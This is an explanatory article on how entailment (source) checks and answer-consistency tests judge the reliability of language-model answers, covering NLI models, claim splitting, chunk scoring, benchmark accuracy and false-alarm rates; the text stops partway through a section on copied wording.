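# Entailment checks and answer-consistency tests for judging whether a language model's answers are reliable

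## What entailment checks and consistency tests measure

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, write as fluently when they are wrong as when they are right. Few people have time to look up every answer, so researchers have built automatic checks that estimate which answers are reliable. Two kinds of check work from text alone. A source check (or entailment check) tests whether a given or retrieved text supports the claims in an answer. A claim is a single statement that can be true or false by itself. A consistency test collects several answers to the same question, or to an equivalent one, and measures whether they agree.

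*Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) uses the example question "What is the target of Sotorasib?" Sotorasib is a cancer drug that targets KRAS G12C, a mutant form of the KRAS protein. A model might wrongly answer that the drug targets KRAS G12D, a different mutant.

A source check compares the answer with a reliable description of the drug, such as "Sotorasib inhibits KRAS G12C". Here the two conflict, so the answer fails. A consistency test needs no description of the drug. A program asks the model the same question ten times, with some randomness switched on so that the replies, called samples, can differ. If six samples name G12C and four name G12D, they cannot all be right. This is a reason to distrust any one of them, but the split does not show which mutant the drug targets.

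Either check can pass a wrong answer. If all ten samples had contained G12D, that answer would have passed the consistency test. A misprint in the description could also have caused the source check to approve G12D.

### Entailment and the models that detect it

One text, the premise, entails another, the hypothesis, if a reader who accepts the premise would conclude that the hypothesis is true. This standard is looser than logical proof. *7th TEXTUAL ENTAILMENT CHALLENGE @ TAC 2011* (2011), guidelines from the US standards agency NIST for a contest between entailment programs, requires only that a person reading the premise would typically infer that the hypothesis is most likely true. The reader may use background knowledge to get from premise to hypothesis, but that knowledge must not be enough by itself. A soup recipe therefore does not entail that Paris is the capital of France, even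 though nearly everyone who reads the recipe already believes it.

A premise can entail a hypothesis, contradict it, or be neutral towards it. Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015), in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*, illustrate these three labels with the photo caption "Two dogs are running through a field." The caption entails "There are animals outdoors" and contradicts "The pets are sitting on a couch." It is neutral towards "Some puppies are running to catch a stick", which may or may not be true of the photo.

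A natural language inference (NLI) model assigns these labels automatically. Developers usually take a neural network already trained on general text and train it further on pairs labelled by people. Bowman and colleagues had about 2,500 crowd workers write hypotheses for photo captions, which produced 570,152 pairs. Captions use a narrow range of English, so *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference* (Williams, Nangia and Bowman, 2017) added 433,000 pairs from ten kinds of text, including telephone calls, government reports and fiction. The labels are not always clear-cut. In both collections, five people labelled each pair in a subset used to check the labels, and all five agreed on only 58% of those pairs.

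An NLI model usually outputs three scores, one per label, which software converts into probabilities that add up to 100%. Laurer's *DeBERTa-v3-base-mnli*, a freely available model, matches the human label on 90% of test pairs from the same kinds of text as its training data. Some models omit a label. One, shared by the user potsawee on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, has no neutral output. Given a news sentence about reports on the footballer Kyle Walker's private life, it assigns "Kyle Walker has a personal issue" a 70.8% probability of entailment and 29.2% of contradiction. These two probabilities must always add up to 100%, so even a claim about a subject the source never mentions is split between entailment and contradiction.

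*Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (2018) showed that a program can predict the labels of hypotheses in entailment training data from their wording, without seeing the premises. Hypotheses containing negation, for instance, tend to be labeled as contradictions. A model trained on such data may learn the crowd workers' writing habits along with the relation between premise and hypothesis. It could then score a claim containing "not" as a contradiction mainly because of that word, whatever the source says.

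Source checks and consistency tests both use entailment. A source check tests only whether the source, as premise, entails the claim, as hypothesis. A consistency test uses entailment to decide whether two sampled answers mean the same thing, and Farquhar and colleagues require each answer to entail the other. Entailment in one direction is not enough, because a specific answer can entail a vaguer one. "Sotorasib targets KRAS G12C" entails "Sotorasib targets a KRAS mutant", but the second answer does not entail the first, since the mutant could be G12D.

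Context matters both when comparing sampled answers with each other and when checking a claim against a source. "Paris" alone entails nothing, as Farquhar and colleagues point out, but as a reply to "What is the capital of France?" it entails "The capital of France is Paris", so the comparison has to include the question. In a harder case that Bowman and colleagues discuss, "A boat sank in the Pacific Ocean" contradicts "A boat sank in the Atlantic Ocean" only if both sentences describe the same event. Two sampled answers to the same question normally describe the same event, but a source and a claim may not.

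### True, supported and stable

An answer is true if it matches the world, supported if a particular text entails it, and stable if the model keeps giving it. An answer can have any one of these properties without the other two, though people often treat them as the same property.

An answer can be true without being supported or stable. For example, someone might read one of the six samples that name G12C and have only a leaflet on how to store the tablets to check it against. The answer is true, but the leaflet does not support it, and it is unstable because the four other samples do not name G12C.

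A claim can have support without being true or consistent across a model's answers. NIST's guidelines include the hypothesis "Lance Armstrong is a Tour de France winner", and the annotators marked several news sentences from August 2005 as entailing it. In 2012 the cycling authorities stripped Armstrong of the titles. The old sentences still entail the claim, though it is no longer true. If a model now answers sometimes that Armstrong is a Tour winner and sometimes that the titles no longer stand, its answers are also inconsistent.

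Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi (2026), in *Rethinking Hallucinations*, supply an example of stability alone. They gave two versions of a small model, Llama3-8B, a multiple-choice question about a pregnant patient whose doctors were testing for Lyme disease, and shuffled the order of the options. One version changed its answer with the order. The other kept choosing tetracycline, a wrong answer and a drug with known risks in pregnancy. No source text was involved. (Shuffling options is a different disturbance from drawing fresh samples, but the lesson is the same.)

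Truth is also hard to label because the correct answer can change over time. *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (2026) lists the reply that 19 member states use the euro as a factual error and gives 20 as the correct number. Bulgaria adopted the euro in January 2026, which raised the number to 21.

Much of the literature uses "hallucination" for both false answers and unsupported ones. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) separates factuality hallucinations, which contradict real-world knowledge, from faithfulness hallucinations, which depart from the prompt or the supplied context. It also notes that the many competing taxonomies overlap. Readers of any paper on hallucination detection therefore have to check which kind of failure it counts.

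A source check measures whether a source supports an answer. It shows whether the answer is true only to the extent that the source is accurate and covers the answer's claims. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues, 2026) formally distinguishes support from truth. An answer fails the support criterion if it contains any claim that the reference text does not entail. It fails the truth criterion only if the reference contradicts a claim or if a specific, checkable claim is untrue. A correct answer that adds a true detail missing from the reference therefore fails the support criterion but passes the truth criterion.

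A consistency test measures the stability of a model's answers, which is statistically linked to their truth because a model that is guessing tends to guess differently each time. Ganesh and colleagues examined how close this link is, using 16 models, three multiple-choice benchmarks and four error-detection techniques, most of them based on a model's uncertainty about its own output. They compared each technique's average scores for right and wrong answers, and then for answers that stayed the same or changed when the prompt was altered. At the 5% significance level, eleven of the twelve combinations of technique and benchmark separated stable from unstable answers, and six separated right from wrong answers. None of the techniques separated right from wrong answers on TruthfulQA, a benchmark built around popular misconceptions, where most errors are stable.

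The paper's conclusion that such techniques detect consistency and not correctness is a little too strong for these figures. SelfCheck, which adapts a method of comparing samples, distinguished correct from incorrect answers on two of the three benchmarks. It also distinguished stable from unstable answers on two. Averaging the scores discards information, as Ganesh and colleagues acknowledge.

### Confabulations and repeated errors

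A confabulation is a wrong answer that is also arbitrary, meaning that it changes from one sample to the next. The G12D reply, which appears in four of ten samples, is an example.

A repeated error is a wrong answer that the model gives in every sample. *Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) calls this a self-consistent error.

Consistency tests are meant to catch confabulations. The test by Farquhar and colleagues scores how widely a model's sampled answers vary in meaning. They say it does not guarantee factuality, because it does not help when a model has learned a common misconception or reasons wrongly in a systematic way. Consistency tests cannot detect errors that a model repeats across samples, and Tan and colleagues found that such errors were no rarer in larger models.

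Whether an error counts as repeated depends partly on the procedure. Tan and colleagues drew 15 samples in addition to the model's default answer, and counted an error as repeated only when all 16 answers meant the same thing. They put an error that appeared in 15 of the 16 answers in the other category, though a consistency test would barely detect it. With fewer samples, more errors would count as repeated.

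### Measuring how often a check is right

The catch rate of a check is the share of wrong answers, or of unsupported claims, that it flags. The false-alarm rate is the share of correct answers, or of supported claims, that it flags. Neither figure means much without the other, as an experiment by Valjakka and colleagues illustrates. Three small models each answered 300 questions, and a human annotator judged the truth of all 900 answers. An NLI model then compared each answer with the short reference answer in the question set and flagged it if the probability of entailment was below 0.5. Added up over the three models, the counts are:

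| | Wrong answers | Right answers |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 395 | 468 |
| Not flagged | 6 | 31 |
| Total | 401 | 499 |

The catch rate is high, at 395 out of 401 (98.5%), but so is the false-alarm rate, at 468 out of 499 (93.8%). Balanced accuracy is the average of the catch rate and the share of good items left unflagged. Here those are 98.5% and 6.2%, so balanced accuracy is 52.4%, compared with 50% for guessing.

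The NLI model is not the only cause of these results. The references were short, so an answer could include a true detail that its reference did not support. Valjakka and colleagues also had a language model, GPT-5-mini, judge the same answers under different instructions, which varied mainly in what it had to look for. When told to apply a support criterion, it had a false-alarm rate of 51%. When it was told to flag only contradictions and false claims, that rate dropped to 12%, while its catch rate fell from 96% to 84% and its balanced accuracy rose from 73% to 86%.

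Those rates all depend on a threshold, such as the 0.5 above. AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) summarises a check's scores without one. It is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen right one, with 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking. Suppose two wrong answers score 0.9 and 0.4, and two right answers score 0.5 and 0.1. The wrong answer scores higher in three of the four possible pairs of a wrong and a right answer, so the AUROC is 0.75. AUROC measures only the ranking, not how many false alarms to expect at a particular threshold.

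Papers disagree about which class to call "positive". *HalluScan* (2026) calls hallucinated answers positive, so its "recall" is the catch rate and its "precision" is the share of flagged answers that are wrong (46% in the table). Tan and colleagues call wrong answers negative, so a "false positive" is a wrong answer that the check missed, whereas in *HalluScan* it would be a false alarm. AUROC stays the same when both the score and the class are reversed, so it is unaffected by the fact that *OpenHalDet* (2026) gives high scores to risky answers while Farquhar and colleagues give them to trustworthy ones. From here on, the figures are catch rates and false-alarm rates where possible, because those terms mean the same thing under either convention.

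### Which check to use

A source check is suitable when there is a trusted text to check the answer against, such as the contract or patient record the question is about. A person has to judge whether that text is trustworthy, because the check doesn't test this. A consistency test is the alternative when no such text exists. Agreement among the samples is weak evidence that the answer is reliable, and disagreement is a warning.

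It is best to use both checks where possible, because they catch different errors. An entailment check against a good source can catch an error that the model repeats in every sample, which a consistency test would miss. A consistency test can cast doubt on a claim that the source doesn't cover, for which an NLI model can only return "neutral". Some errors will pass both checks. For example, a model trained on newspapers from 2005 might name Lance Armstrong as a Tour de France winner in every sample, and an entailment check against the same newspapers would support that answer, even though he was stripped of his titles in 2012.

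## How to check an answer against a source

A source check breaks an answer into claims, compares each claim with the source, and combines the results into a verdict on the whole answer. Every step involves a choice, and a bad choice early on can make a correct answer fail the check. If no source is at hand, a program also has to search for evidence, and that search can go wrong.

### Splitting the answer into claims

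Some checkers treat each sentence of the answer as one claim. This takes little work and keeps every qualification in place, but a sentence can be partly right. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, hired freelancers to check biographies written by ChatGPT and two other systems. ChatGPT's sentences contained 4.4 pieces of information on average, and about 40% of the sentences mixed supported and unsupported information. *FActScore* therefore splits text into atomic facts, short sentences that each convey one piece of information.

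Splitting an answer into very small claims can remove the context that makes them true. *TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) discusses the sentence "As of 2026, France has a population of 64.5 million, excluding overseas departments." Splitting it as finely as possible produces "France has a population of 64.5 million", which conflicts with any source that counts the overseas departments. Keeping the sentence whole avoids this, but then a wrong year makes the entire claim fail even if the population figure is right. TriQua stores a core statement with its qualifiers (here the year and the exclusion) and has the checker mark which part is wrong, so an answer gets credit for the parts that are right.

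Splitting also multiplies the work. *MiniCheck* (2024), which introduced a family of small checking models, reports that biographies of 110 to 150 words contain 26 to 41 atomic facts, so checking each fact against five documents takes 130 to 205 comparisons. In the paper's tests, splitting sentences took two to four times as much work but made almost no difference to GPT-4's accuracy. It helped some smaller checkers and hurt others. Checking whole sentences therefore seems a sensible default when the source is at hand. Splitting is still useful for showing a reader which part of a sentence failed, and it may be necessary when each fact needs its own search.

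*ElementCheck* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) splits only complicated sentences. Its program lists the pairs of entities that a sentence links and treats them as a graph. If the graph has separate pieces, or if two connected entities are more than three links apart, the program checks each pair separately. Otherwise it checks the sentence as a whole.

Parts of an answer may make no factual claim. *TRUE* (2022), a comparison of checking methods, includes a chatbot reply that begins "I've never heard of stamps". No source text could entail that remark, so a checker may flag it. It makes sense to filter out such remarks, along with opinions and instructions, but a filter can also discard checkable claims. *VERISCORE* (2024) reports that this happened with the filter in SAFE, an earlier system that checks answers by web search.

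The program that splits the answer into claims can also change the meaning of a sentence or leave out something important. An entailment check can catch some of these mistakes, with the original answer as the premise and each extracted claim as the hypothesis. If the answer does not entail a claim, the splitting program has introduced something new.

### Making each claim stand alone

Suppose an answer reads "Sotorasib is a cancer drug. It inhibits KRAS G12C." The second sentence alone does not identify the drug, so the program should rewrite it as "Sotorasib inhibits KRAS G12C".

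Systems differ in how much context they restore. According to Liu and colleagues, SAFE replaces pronouns and vague references, while VeriScore concentrates on times and places. Others focus on which person or thing a name refers to. SAFE rewrites claims in a separate step, which is easier to inspect but requires more calls to a language model. VeriScore rewrites them while splitting the answer into claims. The *VERISCORE* paper estimates that SAFE's instructions for rewriting and filtering cost about $1.70 per 100 claims, excluding the text of the claims.

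Rewriting claims matters less when the source is already at hand. In *MiniCheck*'s tests, GPT-4 changed between 11% and 57% of the claims, depending on the dataset, but the checkers' accuracy stayed the same or fell slightly. This is probably because the claim and the source were about the same subject, so the checkers could infer what a pronoun referred to. A search engine that receives only the claim lacks that context, and *MiniCheck* still recommends rewriting for answers that need a search.

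### Cutting the source into chunks

Many checkers can process only a limited amount of text at once, and the standard training data for NLI models consists mostly of single sentences. In *SummaC*, Laban, Schnabel and colleagues (2021) show how a longer premise can mislead such a model. They gave the model a four-sentence document and a three-sentence summary whose last sentence had no support in the document. The model assigned the whole summary a 0.91 probability of entailment. When they compared the texts one pair of sentences at a time, the last summary sentence scored no higher than 0.04 against any sentence in the document.

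Short chunks resemble the training data and make it easy to show a reader where the support is. Longer chunks are more likely to contain all the facts needed to support a claim. Laban and colleagues got their best results with chunks of one or two sentences, and found that a chunk should be at least as long as the claim. Later checkers use longer chunks. AlignScore (2023), for example, uses chunks of about 350 tokens (words or pieces of words). The cuts should fall between sentences. Overlapping neighbouring chunks by a sentence or two helps keep related facts near a cut together, but doesn't help when the facts are pages apart.

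### Scoring the pairs and combining the scores

The checker then scores every pair of a chunk and a claim. Let p(d, c) be the probability it assigns to chunk d entailing claim c. If the source has K chunks, the usual score for a claim is the highest one it gets from any chunk:

S(c) = max { p(d₁, c), p(d₂, c), …, p(d_K, c) }

One passage is enough to support a claim, and most of a long document is irrelevant to it, so averaging over the chunks would make little sense. The claim counts as supported if S(c) is above a cut-off t. *MiniCheck* sets t at 0.5 and notes that small changes to it matter little because most checkers give scores close to 0 or 1. Users with their own labelled examples can choose a cut-off that suits their purpose.

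Under the strict rule that Godbole and Jia (2025), in *Verify with Caution*, apply to whole responses, an answer counts as supported only if all its claims do. For an answer with n claims, this means that the lowest score has to be above the cut-off:

min { S(c₁), S(c₂), …, S(cₙ) } > t

SummaC and AlignScore average the claims' scores instead:

A = [ S(c₁) + S(c₂) + … + S(cₙ) ] / n

For example, suppose a tenant asks a chatbot about a lease. An early clause, which ends up in chunk 1, sets the start date at 1 March and the rent at £900 a month. A clause many pages later, in chunk 2, sets the deposit at two months' rent and gives the landlord 14 days to return it after the tenancy ends. The chatbot's answer makes three claims, with these invented scores:

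| Claim | Chunk 1 | Chunk 2 | Highest score | Result at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The tenancy starts on 1 March. | 0.97 | 0.02 | 0.97 | Supported |
| The landlord has 14 days to return the deposit. | 0.01 | 0.95 | 0.95 | Supported |
| The deposit is £1,800. | 0.06 | 0.31 | 0.31 | Unsupported |

The third claim fails, so the whole answer fails, even though the claim is correct (two months' rent at £900 is £1,800). The rent is in chunk 1 and the rule for the deposit is in chunk 2, so neither chunk alone entails the claim. Scoring the claim against both chunks together could solve the problem, if the checker can do the multiplication. Godbole and Jia found that cutting up documents makes a checker reject more claims of this kind.

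The average of the three scores is 0.74, so the averaging rule would pass this answer. That is the right result here, but the average could easily be just as high if the chatbot had given the deposit as £2,700. *TRUE* notes that averaging can hide a small error in a mostly correct text, and suggests using the minimum instead, though this causes more false alarms.

Taking the highest score over the chunks has two drawbacks. With more chunks, the checker is more likely to give an irrelevant one a high score by mistake. The rule also ignores chunks that contradict the claim. If an amendment at the end of the lease raised the rent to £950, the early clause would still support a claim that the rent is £900.

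Many checkers merge "contradiction" and "neutral" into a single "unsupported" label. Separate labels are more useful where the checker allows them, because a claim that the lease contradicts needs correcting, while one it doesn't mention may only need another source.

### From sentence pairs to synthetic training data

Before SummaC, an NLI model applied directly to summaries had done little better than guessing. Laban and colleagues arranged the entailment scores in a grid, with a row for each document sentence and a column for each summary sentence, then averaged the highest score in each column. In their example, these scores were 0.98, 0.99 and 0.04, so the unsupported third sentence lowered the average from 0.985 to 0.67. They also built a version that depends less on a single high score. For each column, it counts how many scores fall into each of 50 equal bands, then converts these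 counts into one score with a formula learned from 10,000 artificial examples.

Researchers were still testing their methods on separate datasets with different labels. *TRUE* converted 11 of these datasets, covering summaries, dialogue, fact-checking and paraphrases, to the same yes-or-no question of whether a text was consistent with its source, and compared 12 methods on them. An NLI model with 11 billion parameters that processed each source and text whole did about as well as SummaC, which compares pairs of sentences. A method that generated questions about the text and looked for the answers in the source scored slightly lower. Averaging the scores of all three worked better than using any one of them, since their mistakes often differed.

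Wang, Kulkarni and Qi (2024) explain in *Less is More for Improving Automatic Evaluation of Factual Consistency* that AlignScore's developers broadened its training data by converting datasets from seven language tasks, including question answering and paraphrasing, into 4.7 million pairs of a context and a claim. The added data did not make the checker reliable on details. When Wang and colleagues changed "2,000 ft" to "2000 ft" in a claim about mountains, its score fell from 0.98 to 0.02. They trained a better model on about a tenth as much data, after removing poor examples and adding ones with altered names and numbers.

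*MiniCheck* addressed claims that have to be checked against several sentences of the source together. In one example, a summary of an interview states that experts dispute airlines' excuse that weather and labour problems are beyond their control. In the interview, the expert accepts the excuse for weather but rejects it for labour. A checker has to combine several lines of the interview to notice that the summary is wrong about the weather.

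Existing training data contained few such cases, so the developers created them with GPT-4 in two ways. The first method starts from a claim. For each fact in the claim, GPT-4 writes two sentences that support the fact only when read together, then writes a document containing all these sentences. Leaving out one sentence of a pair gives a very similar document that no longer supports the claim. The second method starts from a real document. GPT-4 summarises parts of it, then a program deletes one sentence at a time while GPT-4 judges whether the rest still supports the summary. The two methods produced 14,000 examples. A model with 770 million parameters, trained on these and 21,000 examples from an existing entailment dataset, came close to GPT-4's accuracy at less than a four-hundredth of the cost.

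### Checkers in use in 2026

A general language model can judge whether a source supports a claim when prompted with both. This requires no training, and the prompt can define what counts as support. Valjakka and colleagues' experiment with GPT-5-mini showed that this definition matters a great deal.

A judge can also answer the same questions from both texts and compare the results. In *Consistency Evaluation of News Article Summaries*, Gilhuly and Shahzad (2025) had GPT-3.5-Turbo write yes-or-no questions about a summary, then answer them once from the summary and once from the original article. When the answer from the summary is "yes", a "no" from the article means the two conflict, and an "unknown" means the summary has added something.

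Developers also continue to train specialised checkers. In *InFi-Check*, Bai, Si and colleagues (2026) trained one that returns the relevant passage from the source, the type of error (such as a swapped name), an explanation and a suggested correction. A person can verify this output much faster than a bare "unsupported" label.

In 2026, several companies released decision models, which return probabilities over a fixed set of answers instead of writing text. *GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026) reports that decision models held the top five places in November on LLM-AggreFact, a public ranking of source checkers that grew out of the MiniCheck project: TypeSafe's Jev, Cloudflare's Clef, Perplexity's Decider, Liquid AI's d1-ultra and Bespoke Labs' Nimble. Their output can be used directly as p(d, c), without extracting a verdict from text.

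A panel combines several checkers. GauntletScore, which Hobbs and Hinson's company sells, uses two decision models to check every claim, plus a general language model. The general model is slower and more expensive, so the system skips it when both decision models rate a claim as supported with high confidence. In Hobbs and Hinson's test, the system still used the general model for about four claims in five.

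The system combines the readings by starting from even odds that the claim is supported and multiplying those odds by a factor for each reading. For example, made-up factors of 4 and 3 give odds of 12 to 1, a probability of about 92%. The system caps each factor so that no single reading dominates. A contradiction counts only if two readers agree on it, so the panel raises fewer false alarms than its strictest reader but misses more unsupported claims.

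Other designs aim to save money. Hobbs and Hinson describe RAIM, which learns to combine the judgements of ten small models. Another design, Jev-as-a-Judge, sends a claim to an expensive model only when a cheap decision model is uncertain. A panel is most useful when its members make different mistakes, since checkers that share a weakness will reach the same wrong verdict.

### Checking an answer that comes without a source

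If an answer comes without a source, a program has to retrieve evidence for each claim. FActScore does this for biographies, with Wikipedia as the source. For each atomic fact, it retrieves relevant passages and gives them to a language model along with the fact and the question "True or False?" The answer's score is the share of its facts that Wikipedia supports:

P = supported facts / all facts

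A biography with 20 supported facts out of 25 scores 0.8. *OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source version of the method, explains that this formula assumes that nobody could dispute whether the source supports a fact, that all facts matter equally, and that the source does not contradict itself. Biographies and Wikipedia come reasonably close to meeting these conditions, but political commentary would not.

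The formula also rewards saying very little, because a model that writes one safe sentence can score 100%. SAFE, published in 2024, therefore sets a target number of supported facts, K. It combines P with a second quantity, R, which is the number of supported facts divided by K, up to a maximum of 1:

F₁ = 2PR / (P + R)

An answer with nine supported facts out of ten has a P of 0.9. If K is 30, R is 0.3 and the final score is 0.45. Choosing K means judging how long a good answer should be, so scores that use different values of K are not comparable.

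SAFE searches Google, which lets it check subjects that Wikipedia covers poorly. For subjects that Wikipedia covers well, the choice between the two may matter less. *FactAlign* (2024) replaced Google with a Wikipedia search to save money, and its counts correlated with SAFE's at 0.93 for supported claims and 0.82 for unsupported ones.

VeriScore extracts only verifiable claims and uses each one as a search query. Even this simpler procedure is slow. According to *VeriFastScore* (2025), a typical answer of 14 sentences needs 14 extraction calls, 23 searches and 23 verification calls, which take about 100 seconds in total. VeriScore is still used, for example in *Only Say What You Know* (2026), with GPT-5 as the judge.

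Newer systems are designed to make fewer checks or better searches. ElementCheck starts with one search per sentence and uses the top ten results. TriQua includes a claim's qualifiers in its search query, so a search for the population of France also specifies the year.

### When the search misses the evidence

A passage can't raise a claim's score if the search doesn't find it. If a search of the lease had returned only chunk 1, the claim about the landlord's 14 days would have scored 0.01 instead of 0.95, just like an invented claim. An "unsupported" label can therefore mean that the claim is false, that the source doesn't cover it, or that the search missed the right passage.

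People can make the same mistake. One biography that Min and colleagues examined said Zamfir Arbore was on the staff of *Românul*, a Romanian newspaper. The annotators marked this fact as unsupported. Wikipedia's page on Arbore does not mention it, but the page on the newspaper confirms it.

Sometimes the absence of evidence is informative. Another biography listed *Cleopatra* (1934) among the notable films of the actress Julia Faye, but her Wikipedia page doesn't mention the film, and the film's page doesn't mention her. Since Wikipedia usually lists an actor's notable films, the omission is a good reason to doubt the claim. The actor Kang Ji-hwan's page doesn't mention any donations to charity either, but that is a much weaker reason to doubt that he has made them, because an encyclopedia could easily leave them out.

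A second search can recover some of the missing evidence. When ElementCheck finds too little evidence for part of a complicated sentence, it rewrites that part as a new claim and searches again. If the second search is also inconclusive, ElementCheck uses the label "not enough information" rather than "refuted". Any system should store the retrieved passages with its verdict so that a person can check whether the search found a relevant page.

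## How often source checks are wrong

A checker can misjudge whether a passage supports a claim, even when it has the right passage. On the main public benchmark, the best checkers of November 2026 had a balanced accuracy of about 79.5%, compared with 50% for guessing. Accuracy varies widely between kinds of text, and the average is a poor guide to how many of a checker's flags are correct.

### The LLM-AggreFact benchmark

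LLM-AggreFact combines 11 datasets in which people judged whether a document supports a claim. Most of the claims come from language models' summaries and answers. Annotators marked 6,488 (22%) of the test set's 29,320 claims as unsupported. According to the maintainers' introduction, *A Leaderboard for Grounded Factuality*, the checker always receives the document, so the benchmark does not measure whether a model answers correctly from memory. It also does not test the search for evidence.

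The public ranking averages balanced accuracy over the 11 datasets, counting each equally, although the largest has 16,371 claims and the smallest 358. On 15 November 2026, Nimble-v4-max led the published systems with 79.5%, and the next four scored between 78.5% and 79.0%. Hobbs and Hinson's panel of checkers, GauntletScore, scored 79.51% in their own test, with a 95% interval of 78.5% to 80.5%, so the leading systems are effectively tied.

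Hobbs and Hinson sell GauntletScore, but they froze the system before the test, ran every claim once and published all the verdicts so that others can recompute the score. They could not rule out that the underlying models had been trained on the public test labels, a problem that affects every system in the ranking.

Their breakdown of errors is more useful than the headline score. It covers two commercial decision models, which they call Reader A and Reader B, working alone. Averaged over the datasets, Reader A caught 66.6% of unsupported claims and wrongly flagged 10.9% of supported ones. Reader B's figures were 66.3% and 11.6%. Each therefore let through about one unsupported claim in three. (Hobbs and Hinson wrote the instructions for both, and other instructions might work better.) Reader A's results varied widely:

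| Dataset | Where the claims come from | Catch rate | False-alarm rate | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REVEAL | Steps in models' reasoning | 80.8% | 4.8% | 88.0% |
| WiCE | Wikipedia sentences | 83.4% | 11.7% | 85.8% |
| RAGTruth | Summaries and answers based on supplied text | 78.9% | 7.3% | 85.8% |
| LFQA | Long answers to questions | 75.2% | 5.4% | 84.9% |
| FactCheck-GPT | ChatGPT answers | 83.9% | 21.3% | 81.3% |
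| TofuEval-MeetingBank | Summaries of meetings | 64.7% | 2.7% | 81.0% |
| AggreFact-XSum | One-sentence news summaries | 75.1% | 23.5% | 75.8% |
| ClaimVerify | Answers from AI search engines | 55.2% | 8.1% | 73.5% |
| TofuEval-MediaSum | Summaries of interviews | 47.1% | 2.3% | 72.4% |
| AggreFact-CNN | Longer news summaries | 36.8% | 2.6% | 67.1% |
| ExpertQA | Answers to specialists' questions | 51.3% | 29.9% | 60.7% |

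Other leading systems show the same spread, with the top six published systems all scoring between 59.0% and 60.6% on ExpertQA and between 88.6% and 91.6% on REVEAL. The kind of mistake also changes with the text. Reader A missed almost two thirds of the unsupported summaries in AggreFact-CNN but raised few false alarms there, while on FactCheck-GPT it caught most unsupported claims and wrongly flagged a fifth of the supported ones. Reader A's balanced accuracy was also lower on longer sources, at 80.2% for documents under 200 words and 74.7% for those of 800 words or more. Average rates are therefore a poor guide to how a checker will perform on a particular company's contracts or medical records.

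### Why most flags can be false

How many flags are correct depends on how common unsupported claims are. Suppose a model writes 1,000 claims, of which 50 are unsupported, and a checker has Reader A's average rates:

- True flags: 50 × 0.666 ≈ 33
- False flags: 950 × 0.109 ≈ 104

Only 33 of the 137 flagged claims, or 24%, are actually unsupported. A flag still raises the chance that a claim is unsupported from 5% to 24%, and a pass lowers it to about 2%, since 17 of the 863 claims that passed are unsupported. But deleting every flagged claim would remove about three supported claims for each unsupported one.

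If 500 of the 1,000 claims were unsupported, the same checker would produce 333 true flags and about 55 false ones, so 86% of its flags would be right. A checker can therefore perform well on a test set full of errors but frustrate users with false flags on the output of a good model.

Higher balanced accuracy doesn't solve this problem, because it gives equal weight to performance on supported and unsupported claims, however rare the unsupported ones are. GauntletScore caught 77.2% of unsupported claims and wrongly flagged 18.1% of supported ones, which gives it a better balanced accuracy than Reader A. On the 1,000 claims with 50 errors, those rates would produce 39 true flags and 172 false ones. GauntletScore would therefore catch five more unsupported claims than Reader A but raise 68 more false alarms.

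One of GauntletScore's rules compares the numbers in a claim with those in the source. In the benchmark run, it correctly rejected 29 unsupported claims but also rejected 107 supported ones. Hobbs and Hinson point out that false flags waste experts' time and lead people to ignore the checker.

### False alarms in longer answers

Every extra claim in an answer gives the checker another chance to raise a false alarm. If each supported claim has a probability f of a false flag, and the checker's mistakes are independent, an answer with n supported claims gets at least one false flag with probability

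1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

With f at 11% and ten claims, this is 1 − 0.89¹⁰, or about 69%. The strict rule, which passes an answer only if all its claims pass, would therefore reject more than two thirds of fully supported ten-claim answers.

The true share is probably lower, because the mistakes are not independent. A technical subject, a long source or loose paraphrasing tends to affect a whole answer, so false flags cluster in some answers. Reader A's false-alarm rates in the table above range from 2.3% to 29.9%. Applied to each dataset separately, the formula gives between 21% and 97% of ten-claim answers with at least one false flag, and an average of about 56%. Clustering within each dataset would lower that average further. In the extreme case, where a checker flags either every claim in an answer or none, the share would be only 11%.

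The way to find the real figure is to run the checker on whole answers that people have already confirmed.

### Equally accurate checkers flag different claims

Two checkers with the same score can make quite different mistakes. Godbole and Jia examined this in GPT-4-turbo, GPT-3.5-turbo and three MiniCheck models, using the development set of LLM-AggreFact. All five models are now dated. The GPT versions are from January 2024, and decision models have since outperformed Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B, the strongest of the MiniCheck models. The exact error rates may not apply to newer checkers, but Hobbs and Hinson's 2026 results show some of the same patterns.

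GPT-4-turbo and Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B had similar average balanced accuracy, at 76.2% and 77.4%. To see whether they flagged the same claims, Godbole and Jia divided the number of claims that both flagged by the number that at least one flagged. For example, if two checkers flag 100 claims each and have 60 in common, the overlap is 60 out of 140, or 43%. The overlap between GPT-4-turbo and Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B was below 50% on five of 14 datasets (the paper splits RAGTruth into four) and below 65% on nine. A developer who reads the flagged claims to learn what a model gets wrong could therefore find different problems depending on the checker.

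The checkers also differed in how readily they flagged claims. On ExpertQA, GPT-4-turbo caught 53% of unsupported claims and wrongly flagged 32% of supported ones, while Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B caught 67% and wrongly flagged 47%. Their balanced accuracies were 60.8% and 60.0%.

Newer models still differ in how many unsupported claims they catch and how often they raise false alarms. Hobbs and Hinson compared Reader A with the general language model in their panel on a sample of 2,992 claims. The general model caught 79.5% of unsupported claims and Reader A caught 67.8%, but the general model also wrongly flagged 20.3% of supported claims, compared with 10.5% for Reader A. Their balanced accuracy differed by less than one point. That score is therefore a poor basis for choosing between them, whether for a hospital that wants to miss as few unsupported claims as possible or a newsroom whose only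 fact-checker is overworked.

### Copied wording, paraphrase and chunks

Checkers make mistakes partly because they rely on shared wording. Godbole and Jia sorted claims into five groups by the share of each claim's neighbouring word pairs that also appear in the source. In the group with the highest overlap, the checkers caught only about half of the unsupported claims from summaries and long answers.

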